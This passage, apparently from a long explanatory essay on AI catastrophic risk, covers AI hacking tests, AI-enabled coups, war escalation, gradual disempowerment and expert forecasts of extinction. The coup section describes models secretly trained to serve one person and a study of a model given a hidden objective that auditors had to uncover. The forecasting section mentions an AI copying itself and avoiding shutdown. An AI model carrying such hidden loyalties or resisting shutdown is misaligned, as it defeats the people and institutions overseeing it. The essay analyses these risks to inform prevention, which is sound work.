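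The industrial equipment in a power station runs on different systems from an office network. AISI has a separate simulation of industrial systems, called Cooling Tower. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to solve it, in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. This result is more relevant to infrastructure than the Zero Energy result. The success rate was much lower, but the model was older.

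Real attacks have so far been less inventive. In September 2026 software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By late November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). None exploited a new kind of weakness, so ordinary precautions, such as installing updates promptly, would still help. The agency expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, 2026, *Cyber chief*).

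Safeguards on the leading companies' models may delay misuse for only a limited time, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking. The AI Security Institute has since found a narrower gap, though it warns that open-weight models may not match the most recent jumps in ability.

Cyberattacks are nevertheless the easiest of the five dangers to recover from. The NotPetya attack of 2017 did about $10 billion of damage worldwide, but the shipping company Maersk, one of the worst affected, rebuilt its network in about ten days. Physical damage lasts longer because a large transformer can take years to replace, and a blackout of several months could kill a great many people. Even then, the survivors would know how to rebuild the power grid. A cyberattack is more likely to cause permanent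 harm indirectly, for example by starting a war.

### Seizure of power by a small group

Anyone who wants to take over a country needs help from soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow detained the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and sent tanks into the city. Elite troops refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

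*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove a protection against coups, because a leader does not need the consent of soldiers and officials if machines can do their work. The people most likely to attempt a coup this way are therefore those who already have power over AI or armed forces, such as heads of state, generals and the chief executives of AI companies.

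Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of government could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person and will carry out illegal orders. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them, then wait while armies and ministries adopt it. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, hack rivals or design weapons that nobody else has. The plotters wouldn't have to replace a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces stayed out of the way.

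The same machines could then keep the new regime in power. Dictatorships often fall when officials switch sides, when soldiers refuse to shoot protesters, or when a ruler dies without a clear successor. Loyal AI systems would not defect or refuse orders, and the regime could copy them indefinitely. This is how Greaves's "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch" might come about. But a coup in one country leaves other countries free, and they may put pressure on the regime or overtake it. For the harm to be existential, the regime would have to dominate the world or outlast every rival.

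Nobody is known to have attempted a coup like this. The closest evidence on secret loyalties comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The team that could only exchange messages with it failed, and many customers, including some governments, would have no better access. The objective was fairly harmless, and a plotter would presumably work harder to hide a dangerous one.

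Forecasters have considered a slower version, in which elected leaders dismantle democracy from within. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that, if AI advances rapidly, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Without assuming rapid progress, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian states to stay about the same. Not all of the 25% should be attributed to AI, because a person can expect no change and still think there is a fair chance of one. The experts who gave higher numbers argued that AI improves tools for surveillance, censorship and repression.

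To prevent an AI-enabled coup, Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with one, let outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties, and give several independent institutions access to the most capable systems. They also want military AI to obey the law rather than any one commander. This is awkward for people who mainly fear loss of control and want machines that people can always overrule, because a machine that obeys every order would also be ideal for carrying out a coup. Someone has to decide whose orders count, which is as much a political question as a technical one.

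### War and escalation

Governments can cause a catastrophe that none of them wants. AI makes this more likely if it leads them to act before they can check their information. Armed forces already use it to search through intelligence and suggest targets, and a country that takes hours over such decisions may lose to one that takes minutes. This risk is structural, because a more careful general would face the same pressure to decide quickly.

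The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows the pace now possible. Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is about one target every 86 seconds, although many people were working at once and may have chosen some targets earlier.

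One of the strikes killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek reports that US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

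These accounts may be compatible. Software can work as its makers intended and still pass on an old record that describes a school as a military building, and a human can make the final decision without having time to question it. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, Minab is good evidence that terrible errors occur in fast, AI-assisted campaigns, but weak evidence that AI caused this error. The cause also determines whether Minab meets the criteria in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which asked about events driven by AI that kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage.

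The same kind of error would be far more dangerous between nuclear powers. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to decide whether the report was real. He judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles. If warning and response become even faster, an officer in his position may have less time to decide, or may have learned to trust a warning system that is usually right.

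AI could also make nuclear war more tempting. Nuclear powers deter each other because each can strike back after an attack with weapons the other side cannot find. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), Geist and Lohn of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, considered what would happen if AI made it easier to track submarines and mobile launchers. A government that believed its enemy could find its weapons might launch them early for fear of losing them, even if that belief was false. But better monitoring could also reassure governments that no attack is coming, so AI could either raise or lower the risk.

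In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, a scholar of war at King's College London, had language models play the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of them. Models may treat a fictional war as a game, as human players sometimes do. The result is still a good reason not to let such models decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but no government is known to be planning that. The more realistic danger is that tired officials take advice from a system with the same tendency to escalate.

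A large nuclear war is the clearest case of irreversible harm in this group. *Global food insecurity and famine* (Xia et al., 2022) estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly from hunger, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cause crops to fail. Scientists disagree about how much smoke would rise high enough to do this. Even on the worst estimates, billions of people would survive, so whether this would be an existential catastrophe depends on whether they could rebuild.

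The most direct protection is to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons and give them enough time to think. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement did not cover the AI systems that advise those humans.

### Slow erosion

AI could do permanent damage without anyone launching an attack. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the risk of a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms that weaken a society until it can no longer cope with a shock.

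In Kasirzadeh's example, the smaller harms include manipulation, insecure computer systems, mass surveillance, loss of trust and economic disruption. These harms make each other worse. For example, people who no longer trust the news are less likely to follow official advice in an emergency, and a government short of money is slower to repair a damaged grid. A country weakened in these ways might collapse after a cyberattack it would once have survived. The attack would look like the cause, even though the earlier harms had left the country vulnerable.

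*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes a different kind of slow decline, which could happen while everyone grows richer. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on their participation. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. As AI takes over these roles, institutions can do well without most people and have less reason to look after them.

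AI could make governments less dependent on their citizens. A state funded by income tax has to keep its citizens productive and fairly content. Some states funded by oil have much less need to, and many of them are autocracies. If most tax came from AI companies, other states might become autocratic too. Controlling protests would also be cheaper, because machines could do the policing.

Kulveit and colleagues think that such changes would reinforce each other. Companies that rely on AI could use their wealth to influence laws, and the new laws could allow more automation. AI-made media could persuade people that these changes were natural. At each step someone would have a good reason to continue, since a company that kept people in jobs machines did better would lose to its competitors. People could lose their influence without any machine disobeying them, and they might find out only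 when they tried to use it.

One objection is that people can have power without being useful. Pensioners do not work, but politicians court them because they vote and own property. Norway remained a democracy after it became rich from oil. These are real counterexamples, but Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and pensioners live among workers the state still depends on. Neither case shows what would happen if the state needed hardly anyone.

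Another objection is that capable AI would help people defend themselves. If everyone had a loyal assistant that understood politics and economics, it could warn them about what was happening and help them organise. This would make the decline harder to miss, but it would not remove the competition that drives it, since each company and country would still fear falling behind if it held back alone. *Pacing the Frontier* described the same problem among AI developers.

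It is also unclear whether the result would be a catastrophe. A population with little power but long, healthy and comfortable lives might have kept much of what makes the future valuable, in which case the loss would not be existential in Greaves's sense. People who value self-government for its own sake will see a greater loss than people who care only about welfare. But even they should worry about whether the comfort would last, because people would lack the power to insist on it.

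There is little direct evidence for any of this so far. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud, 2026) looked for early signs in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, searching for exchanges that might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, for instance because the person let the AI make a personal decision for them. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but they had become more common over time, and users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly. This suggests that some people like handing over their judgement, but it is far from showing that whole societies will lose control of their institutions.

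This route also comes closest to loss of control. At first it is still far from that, because the systems do what their owners want and people could still change course. Later, people might want to reverse the process but find that the economy, the police and the media all depend on systems they cannot replace. Humanity as a whole would then have lost control, even if every AI were still following somebody's instructions. Such a world would also be much easier for AI systems with their own goals to take over.

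Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, limiting the role of AI in important decisions, and strengthening democratic institutions. These measures are vaguer than checking DNA orders, and it would be hard to know when to apply them.

### How the routes compare

| Route | Speed of the harm | Evidence from 2025–2026 | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Weeks to years | A controlled trial and expert forecasts | Societies usually recover, but the disease may remain |
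| Cyberattacks on infrastructure | Hours to months | Strong tests of ability, but without active defenders | Mostly |
| Seizure of power | Days to years | Mainly argument, with some experiments on hidden goals | Perhaps not, if the regime dominates the world |
| War and escalation | Minutes to weeks | One disputed strike and simulated crises | Not after a large nuclear war |
| Slow erosion | Years to decades | Mainly argument, with early data on chatbot use | Easily at first, perhaps never later |

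The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks, which are the easiest to recover from, and much weaker for permanent dictatorship and slow erosion. This is partly unavoidable, since researchers can test whether a model breaks into a network but not whether a regime would last a century. Tests and incidents therefore support only part of premise 1. They show that AI can contribute to serious harm, but the claim that the harm could be permanent relies mostly on historical comparison and reasoning.

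In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, forecasters most often expected a major AI disaster to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower. But the survey counted an AI disaster as major if it caused at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, so these answers are a poor guide to which route is most likely to cause irreversible harm.

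One of these routes can also lead to another. A cyberattack that disabled a nuclear power's warning systems could start a war, and an epidemic could give a leader an excuse to take emergency powers and keep them. The good evidence on hacking is therefore somewhat relevant to the worst outcomes too, though each further step needs its own evidence, as Sienicki and Sienicki argue.

Protection against the fast routes to irreversible harm has to exist beforehand, because nobody can design a DNA-screening law during an epidemic or negotiate a treaty in the minutes after a missile warning. Slow erosion leaves decades to respond, but there may never be a point when the need to respond is obvious.

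## How likely do experts and forecasters think a catastrophe is?

Some researchers have publicly given much higher estimates than Hubinger or Christiano. Klainerman cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of human extinction at about 50% without specifying a timeframe. Klainerman also cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Surveys and forecasting tournaments also include people who might not have volunteered an estimate.

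### AI researchers in 2023

The best-known survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI journals and conferences, and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a median estimate of a 5% chance of human extinction or something about as bad.

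That 5% comes from several questions. Each respondent got one of three versions at random:

- How likely are future advances in AI to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"? (median 5%)
- How likely is this within the next 100 years? (median 5%)
- How likely is the same outcome as a result of people's inability to control future advanced AI systems? (median 10%)

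Nearly all respondents also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, as in 2016 and 2022.

Most of these researchers (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The share of researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, during ChatGPT's first year on the market. These figures are now out of date, because the survey came before the AI agents that worried so many people in 2026.

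Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported an objection from Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, that the questions presuppose the danger because they ask people to assume that someone will build high-level machine intelligence. He is right about the question on long-run effects, which included that assumption. Someone who answered 5% to that question, but sees only a 50% chance that anyone ever builds such machines, would put the overall risk from them at 2.5%.

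Grace replies in *FAQ* that all four questions gave similar answers. The three about extinction did not tell respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, and their medians were no lower. This answers Dietterich's specific complaint well, but it is weaker evidence that wording doesn't matter, because the four questions are so alike, all mentioning extinction and asking for a percentage.

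Among these four questions, people asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave a median twice as high as people asked about extinction from AI in general. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI might cause extinction. The means also differ more than the medians do. The mean for "extremely bad" outcomes was 9%, but the mean answer to the general question about extinction was 16.2%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). One possible reason is that the question on long-run effects made people leave room for four outcomes besides "extremely bad".

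Wording mattered far more when AI Impacts asked about timing. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

Critics also suspect that people who were already afraid of AI were more likely to take part. Only 15% of those invited did, though that is not unusual for a survey of this size. A similar survey by researchers at University College London had a response rate of 4%. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction.

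Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people also gave a median of 5%. This is Grace's best evidence that worried activists did not produce the survey's result. But if people who have hardly considered the question give the same answer as everyone else, 5% may just be the number people write down when something seems unlikely and they can't rule it out.

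The median also doesn't show how widely respondents disagreed. Kauk reports that the middle 90% of answers to the general question ran from 0% to 70%. A policymaker who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean of 16.2% rather than the median of 5%, for the same reason that Bengio wants pollsters to average over the whole spread of answers. But the mean depends heavily on a few people. The most worried 5% of respondents, who answered 70% or more, account for at least 3.5 of those 16.2 percentage points.

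### Superforecasters against experts

AI researchers know the technology, but few have any record as forecasters. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought experts together with superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions. Participants made forecasts alone and then in teams, and had a financial incentive to persuade one another (Karger et al., *Forecasting Existential Risks*, 2023).

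One question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues give the medians:

- superforecasters: 0.38%
- experts on nuclear and biological risks: 2%
- AI experts: 3%
- experts on existential risk in general: 4.75%

The AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters', but neither figure is precise. With so few participants, the AI experts' true median could plausibly lie between 0.5% and 10%, and the superforecasters' between 0.1% and 0.75%. The organisers also recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, so these experts may have been more worried than other AI experts.

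Participants also estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The superforecasters put it at about 2% and the AI experts at 12%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between the groups' estimates, even though each group had read the other's arguments.

In 2023 the institute tried to find out why by recruiting 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify the source of their disagreement. Half were experts worried about AI, and half were sceptics, most of them superforecasters. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) reports that after about eight weeks of reading and debate, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%.

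Everyone used the same definition of existential catastrophe, which was extinction or a collapse that kept either the world's population below a million or its annual output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. This is much stricter than Greaves's definition. It excludes a permanent world dictatorship with a healthy economy, so neither figure covers that danger.

The participants then looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was independent testers finding an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they expected that learning whether this had happened would narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one. Most of the disagreement was therefore not about what AI will be able to do in the next few years, so better tests alone are unlikely to resolve it.

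The two groups differed in what they treated as normal. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human being is very hard. They thought people would have time to notice problems and respond. The worried experts started from the history of species. The arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, has often been fatal to others, such as the large mammals of several continents. Both starting points are reasonable, but it is hard to say which is the better guide to advanced AI because the technology has no close precedent.

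The two groups were much closer on a longer timescale. Asked whether AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the worried group 40%. Most of the sceptics therefore still saw a risk of severe harm from advanced AI, but thought it was further away and less likely to be irreversible.

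### The expert panel of 2026

The best source of more recent estimates is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, through which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked them about major risks. As in the 2022 tournament, it defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

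The experts answered separately for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% by the same dates if it is rapid.

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is true for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold, so the experts think speed matters most in the next few years. In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists said the risk rises because faster progress leaves governments and societies less time to adapt.

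The rapid figures apply only if progress is rapid, so they are not simple forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that, in an earlier round, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match to reality. The institute first presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after criticism. An expected share of votes is not the same as a probability of winning. If everyone expected 45% of the panel to choose "rapid" in a close vote, they might still think "rapid" was quite unlikely to win.

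If one nevertheless uses 23% as a rough probability of rapid progress, and applies the figure for slow progress to all other cases, the overall chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is 0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2%, or about 4%. This probably understates the panel's view of the risk, because some futures lie between slow and rapid progress. It may also be out of date, because thousands of AI agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem since the survey closed. That is hard to reconcile with AI being only an assistant, although the rapid scenario also requires great skill at physical work.

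The panel's answers are also relevant to premise 5. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of this century's catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

Respondents thought smaller disasters were far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70%, and the public only 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happens, it is as likely as not to happen by 2035, which for the experts implies roughly a 31% chance by that date.

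Surprisingly, the superforecasters gave a higher figure than the experts here in 2026, though they had been far less worried about extinction in the 2022 tournament. They seem to expect AI to cause accidents and attacks, as other technologies have, but to doubt that any of these would grow into a global disaster. Their higher figure in 2026 makes it unlikely that they simply have more faith in technology.

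The panel disagreed about that step. Some members expected smaller disasters to act as warnings and lead to protective laws long before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The panel also gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, which lends this view some support. But it depends on the warnings coming first, and a pandemic that an AI helped someone design might not follow smaller ones.

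Experts also thought political harm more likely than mass death. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies become authoritarian by 2040 if AI advances rapidly, and a 5% chance that three or more do. Bengio applied his 1% ceiling to both extinction and the destruction of democracies. On these forecasts, the risk to democracies is much more likely than the risk of extinction to exceed that ceiling, though losing two or three democracies would fall far short of losing all of them.

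### Researchers and language models in November 2026

A survey of AI researchers, covered in the press in early November 2026, found that more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Opinion may have shifted a good deal since 2023. That year, AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower pace while 39% chose a faster one. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the two surveys may have reached different kinds of researcher and the 2023 survey did not offer "stopping" as an option.

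Whether researchers want to slow AI development also doesn't show how large they think the risk is. A researcher who finds the idea of extinction absurd might want a slower pace because of concerns about jobs or misinformation. Another might put the chance of extinction at 10% and still oppose a slowdown because less careful competitors would ignore it.

The same month, Kauk put AI Impacts' general question about extinction to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower range than the human researchers gave. In 88% of answers the most likely cause was loss of control, and it was almost never malicious use.

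The models' apparent consensus adds almost nothing to the human surveys. Language models learn from largely the same body of text, which includes news reports about these surveys, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Developers also shape how their models respond on sensitive subjects. Asking 241 models is therefore more like asking 241 students who have read the same textbook than asking 241 experts. Kauk found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, produced higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. That might reflect better judgement or differences in how companies train their best models.

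### Why the answers differ so much

| Exercise | Who answered, and when | Outcome | Period | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion tournament (Karger and colleagues) | Superforecasters and AI experts, June–October 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3% |
| Same tournament | Same groups | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | Superforecasters about 2%, AI experts 12% |
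| Adversarial collaboration (Rosenberg and colleagues) | 22 people chosen for their opposing views, 2023 | Extinction or a collapse lasting a million years | By 2100 | Sceptics 0.12%, worried experts 20% |
| AI Impacts survey (Grace and colleagues) | 2,778 AI authors, October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None, or 100 years | 5% (10% in one version) |
| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Slow progress: 0.08%, 1%, 2%. Rapid: 1%, 5%, 10% |
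| Same panel | AI experts, superforecasters and the public | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | By 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |
| Researcher survey (Sandle) | AI researchers, reported November 2026 | None (a question about policy) | – | More than half favour slowing or stopping |
| Language models (Kauk) | 241 models, November 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% |

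Much of the spread comes from how bad an event has to be before it counts. The 2026 panel shows this most clearly, because the same experts gave estimates for the same date. They put the chance of an AI disaster with at least 50 deaths by 2050 at 62%, but the chance of one that kills a tenth of humanity at only 1% to 5%. In the 2022 tournament, raising the threshold from a tenth of humanity to all of it cut the AI experts' median by three quarters and the superforecasters' by more than four fifths. A low threshold also helps explain the high estimates in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, where $100 billion of losses was enough to count as a catastrophe. Its 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing one within five years.

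These outcomes differ in kind as well as severity. The AI Impacts questions include permanent disempowerment, which could happen without any deaths, whereas the panel's question covers only deaths. Someone who thinks humanity will peacefully lose its influence to machines could answer 50% to the former and close to zero to the latter.

The time period also affects the estimates, though less consistently. In the rapid scenario, the panel's figure is ten times higher for 2100 than for 2030. Yet the AI Impacts respondents gave the same median whether the question was limited to 100 years or had no time limit. They may have expected any danger to arrive within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the time limit. In the second case, their 5% can't be converted into a yearly risk.

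Estimates also depend on who is asked. On the same question in 2022, group medians ranged from 0.38% for superforecasters to 4.75% for specialists in existential risk. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who fear a catastrophe are more likely to make a career of preventing one, which is partly why they are in these samples. But they have also studied the subject more than anyone else, and a survey can't separate the effect of selection from the effect of knowledge.

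A large disagreement remains that differences in definition can't explain. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills every human within ten years above 10%. The median expert on the 2026 panel, even assuming rapid progress, puts the chance of a tenth of humanity dying by 2050 at only 5%. Hubinger's estimate should be much lower than the median expert's, because his outcome is far worse and his period is less than half as long, but it is more than twice as high.

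In the adversarial collaboration, one side's estimate was 0.12% and the other's was 20%, about 170 times as high. Differences in definition, date or reading can't explain this gap, because these were the same for both sides. The organisers chose these people because they disagreed, so the typical gap between two informed people is smaller, but informed people can evidently remain this far apart after weeks of careful argument.

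The sceptics' 0.12% is a risk of about one in 64,000 a year if spread evenly over the years to 2100. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a given American would be about seven times as likely to die in a road accident in any year as in the catastrophe. The worried group's 20% comes to about one in 350 a year, or about 27 times the risk of dying on the roads. At that level, ordinary concern for one's own safety is reason enough to act. The sceptics' figure implies only a slight danger to any one person, so the case for priority has to rest on everyone dying at once. The sceptics can therefore accept premise 2 and still reject the argument at premise 4.

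## Are these probabilities reliable enough to act on?

A government that wanted to act on the adversarial collaboration's estimates would have no obvious way to choose between the sceptics' figure and the worried experts'. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) conclude in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that it should use neither. They don't object to forecasting as an academic exercise, or to companies using it for their own decisions. But they think a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept, and that no existing estimate of extinction risk has one.

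### Three sources of probability

Most estimates of risk come from past frequencies. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of a crash by counting crashes among similar drivers. Choosing a different group of similar drivers might change the answer by 20% or so, which an insurer can tolerate. Human extinction caused by AI has no comparably similar past cases to count. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with many deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The adversarial collaboration supports their view, since much of the disagreement came from whether to base estimates on the history of species or on the usual slow pace of change.

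A model of how a catastrophe would happen can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have never watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Physicists can roughly estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. These methods work because asteroids follow known laws. The future of AI depends on inventions and governments, which nobody can model in the same way. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a machine would need to match a human brain, but their assumptions are much less certain, and the result would not show whether people could control the machine.

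The remaining basis for these probabilities is expert judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction risk ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the participants' written explanations were mostly speculation that anyone might offer, such as an AI that cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold. They think skill and training can't produce good forecasts without useful evidence.

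Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the errors tend to overstate the risk, partly because people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They deliberately leave out the reasons why estimates might be too low, on the grounds that campaigners who use high estimates to justify restrictions have to defend them. Putting the burden of proof on the campaigners is reasonable, but it means that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument can't show that the true risk is low.

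They want governments to choose policies that would help across a range of risk levels, including a negligible one, instead of relying on these numbers. They reject restrictions on AI development and think such restrictions would probably increase the risk.

### The case for rough numbers

A year earlier, the philosopher Huw Price had defended rough estimates in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He points out that decision-makers often have only imprecise and contested probabilities, and can't wait for better ones when doing nothing is itself one of the options. In 1986 engineers warned NASA's managers that cold weather could make the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger*'s rockets fail. The managers launched anyway and the crew of seven died. NASA's managers had been aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its own engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. NASA had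 no long record of launches to settle the matter, but it still had to launch or wait. As Price admits, the comparison with AI is imperfect, because the engineers who gave the warning had designed the part that failed, whereas nobody has yet built the AI that people fear most.

Someone who declines to estimate a risk still acts on some view of it. Suppose insurance on a $300,000 house costs $1,000 a year. An owner who can easily afford it but turns it down is acting as if the yearly chance of losing the house is below about 1 in 300, even if the owner thinks the odds are unknowable. Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, makes a similar point about Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). If restrictions would increase the risk, she asks, by how much? And if a policy suits a range of estimates, which range? Aryeh Englander added in a comment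 on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, that people who are so uncertain about the risk can't be confident that restrictions would make it worse.

This reply is correct, but the owner's refusal implies only an upper limit on the risk, and some decision rules don't use probabilities at all. A government can also choose measures that make sense across a wide range of probabilities. Testing models before release might be worth the cost whether the risk is 0.4% or 12%, and both sides could support it. They disagree about expensive measures, such as a halt to frontier development, which might be wise at 12% and absurd at one in a million. The estimate matters most for these measures, and Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a public justification is most persuasive here.

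The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof, much as Bengio and Klainerman do. Price puts it on those who would set the danger aside, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who would restrict people's freedom. Each rule protects against the mistake its supporters fear more, and neither comes from the evidence about AI.

Another defence of numbers is that words are vaguer. Hickman cites an exercise in which 23 NATO officers interpreted phrases about likelihood very differently. The blogger Scott Alexander observes in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that people might call both a 5% and a 25% chance of reaching Mars "unlikely", though a space agency might make quite different plans for each. He also argues that a probability needn't reveal how much its author knows. For example, someone could give a 50% chance of heads to both a fair coin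 and a coin bent in an unknown direction.

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that people can give probabilities for unique events, but they object that AI forecasts have so little evidence behind them. Alexander's coins illustrate why this matters to a minister who hears "10%" and can't tell how much evidence supports it.

A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a problem that more evidence wouldn't solve. A forecast of extinction normally takes into account what people will do to prevent it. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course for Earth and everyone expected a mission to deflect it, the forecast probability of extinction would be low, but cancelling the mission for that reason would be a disaster. Bengio avoids this problem by assuming in his formula that regulation and society stay as they are. Most of the survey questions didn't specify this, so respondents who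 gave a low probability might think that AI is harmless or expect people to work hard to make it so.

### The 2025 accuracy check

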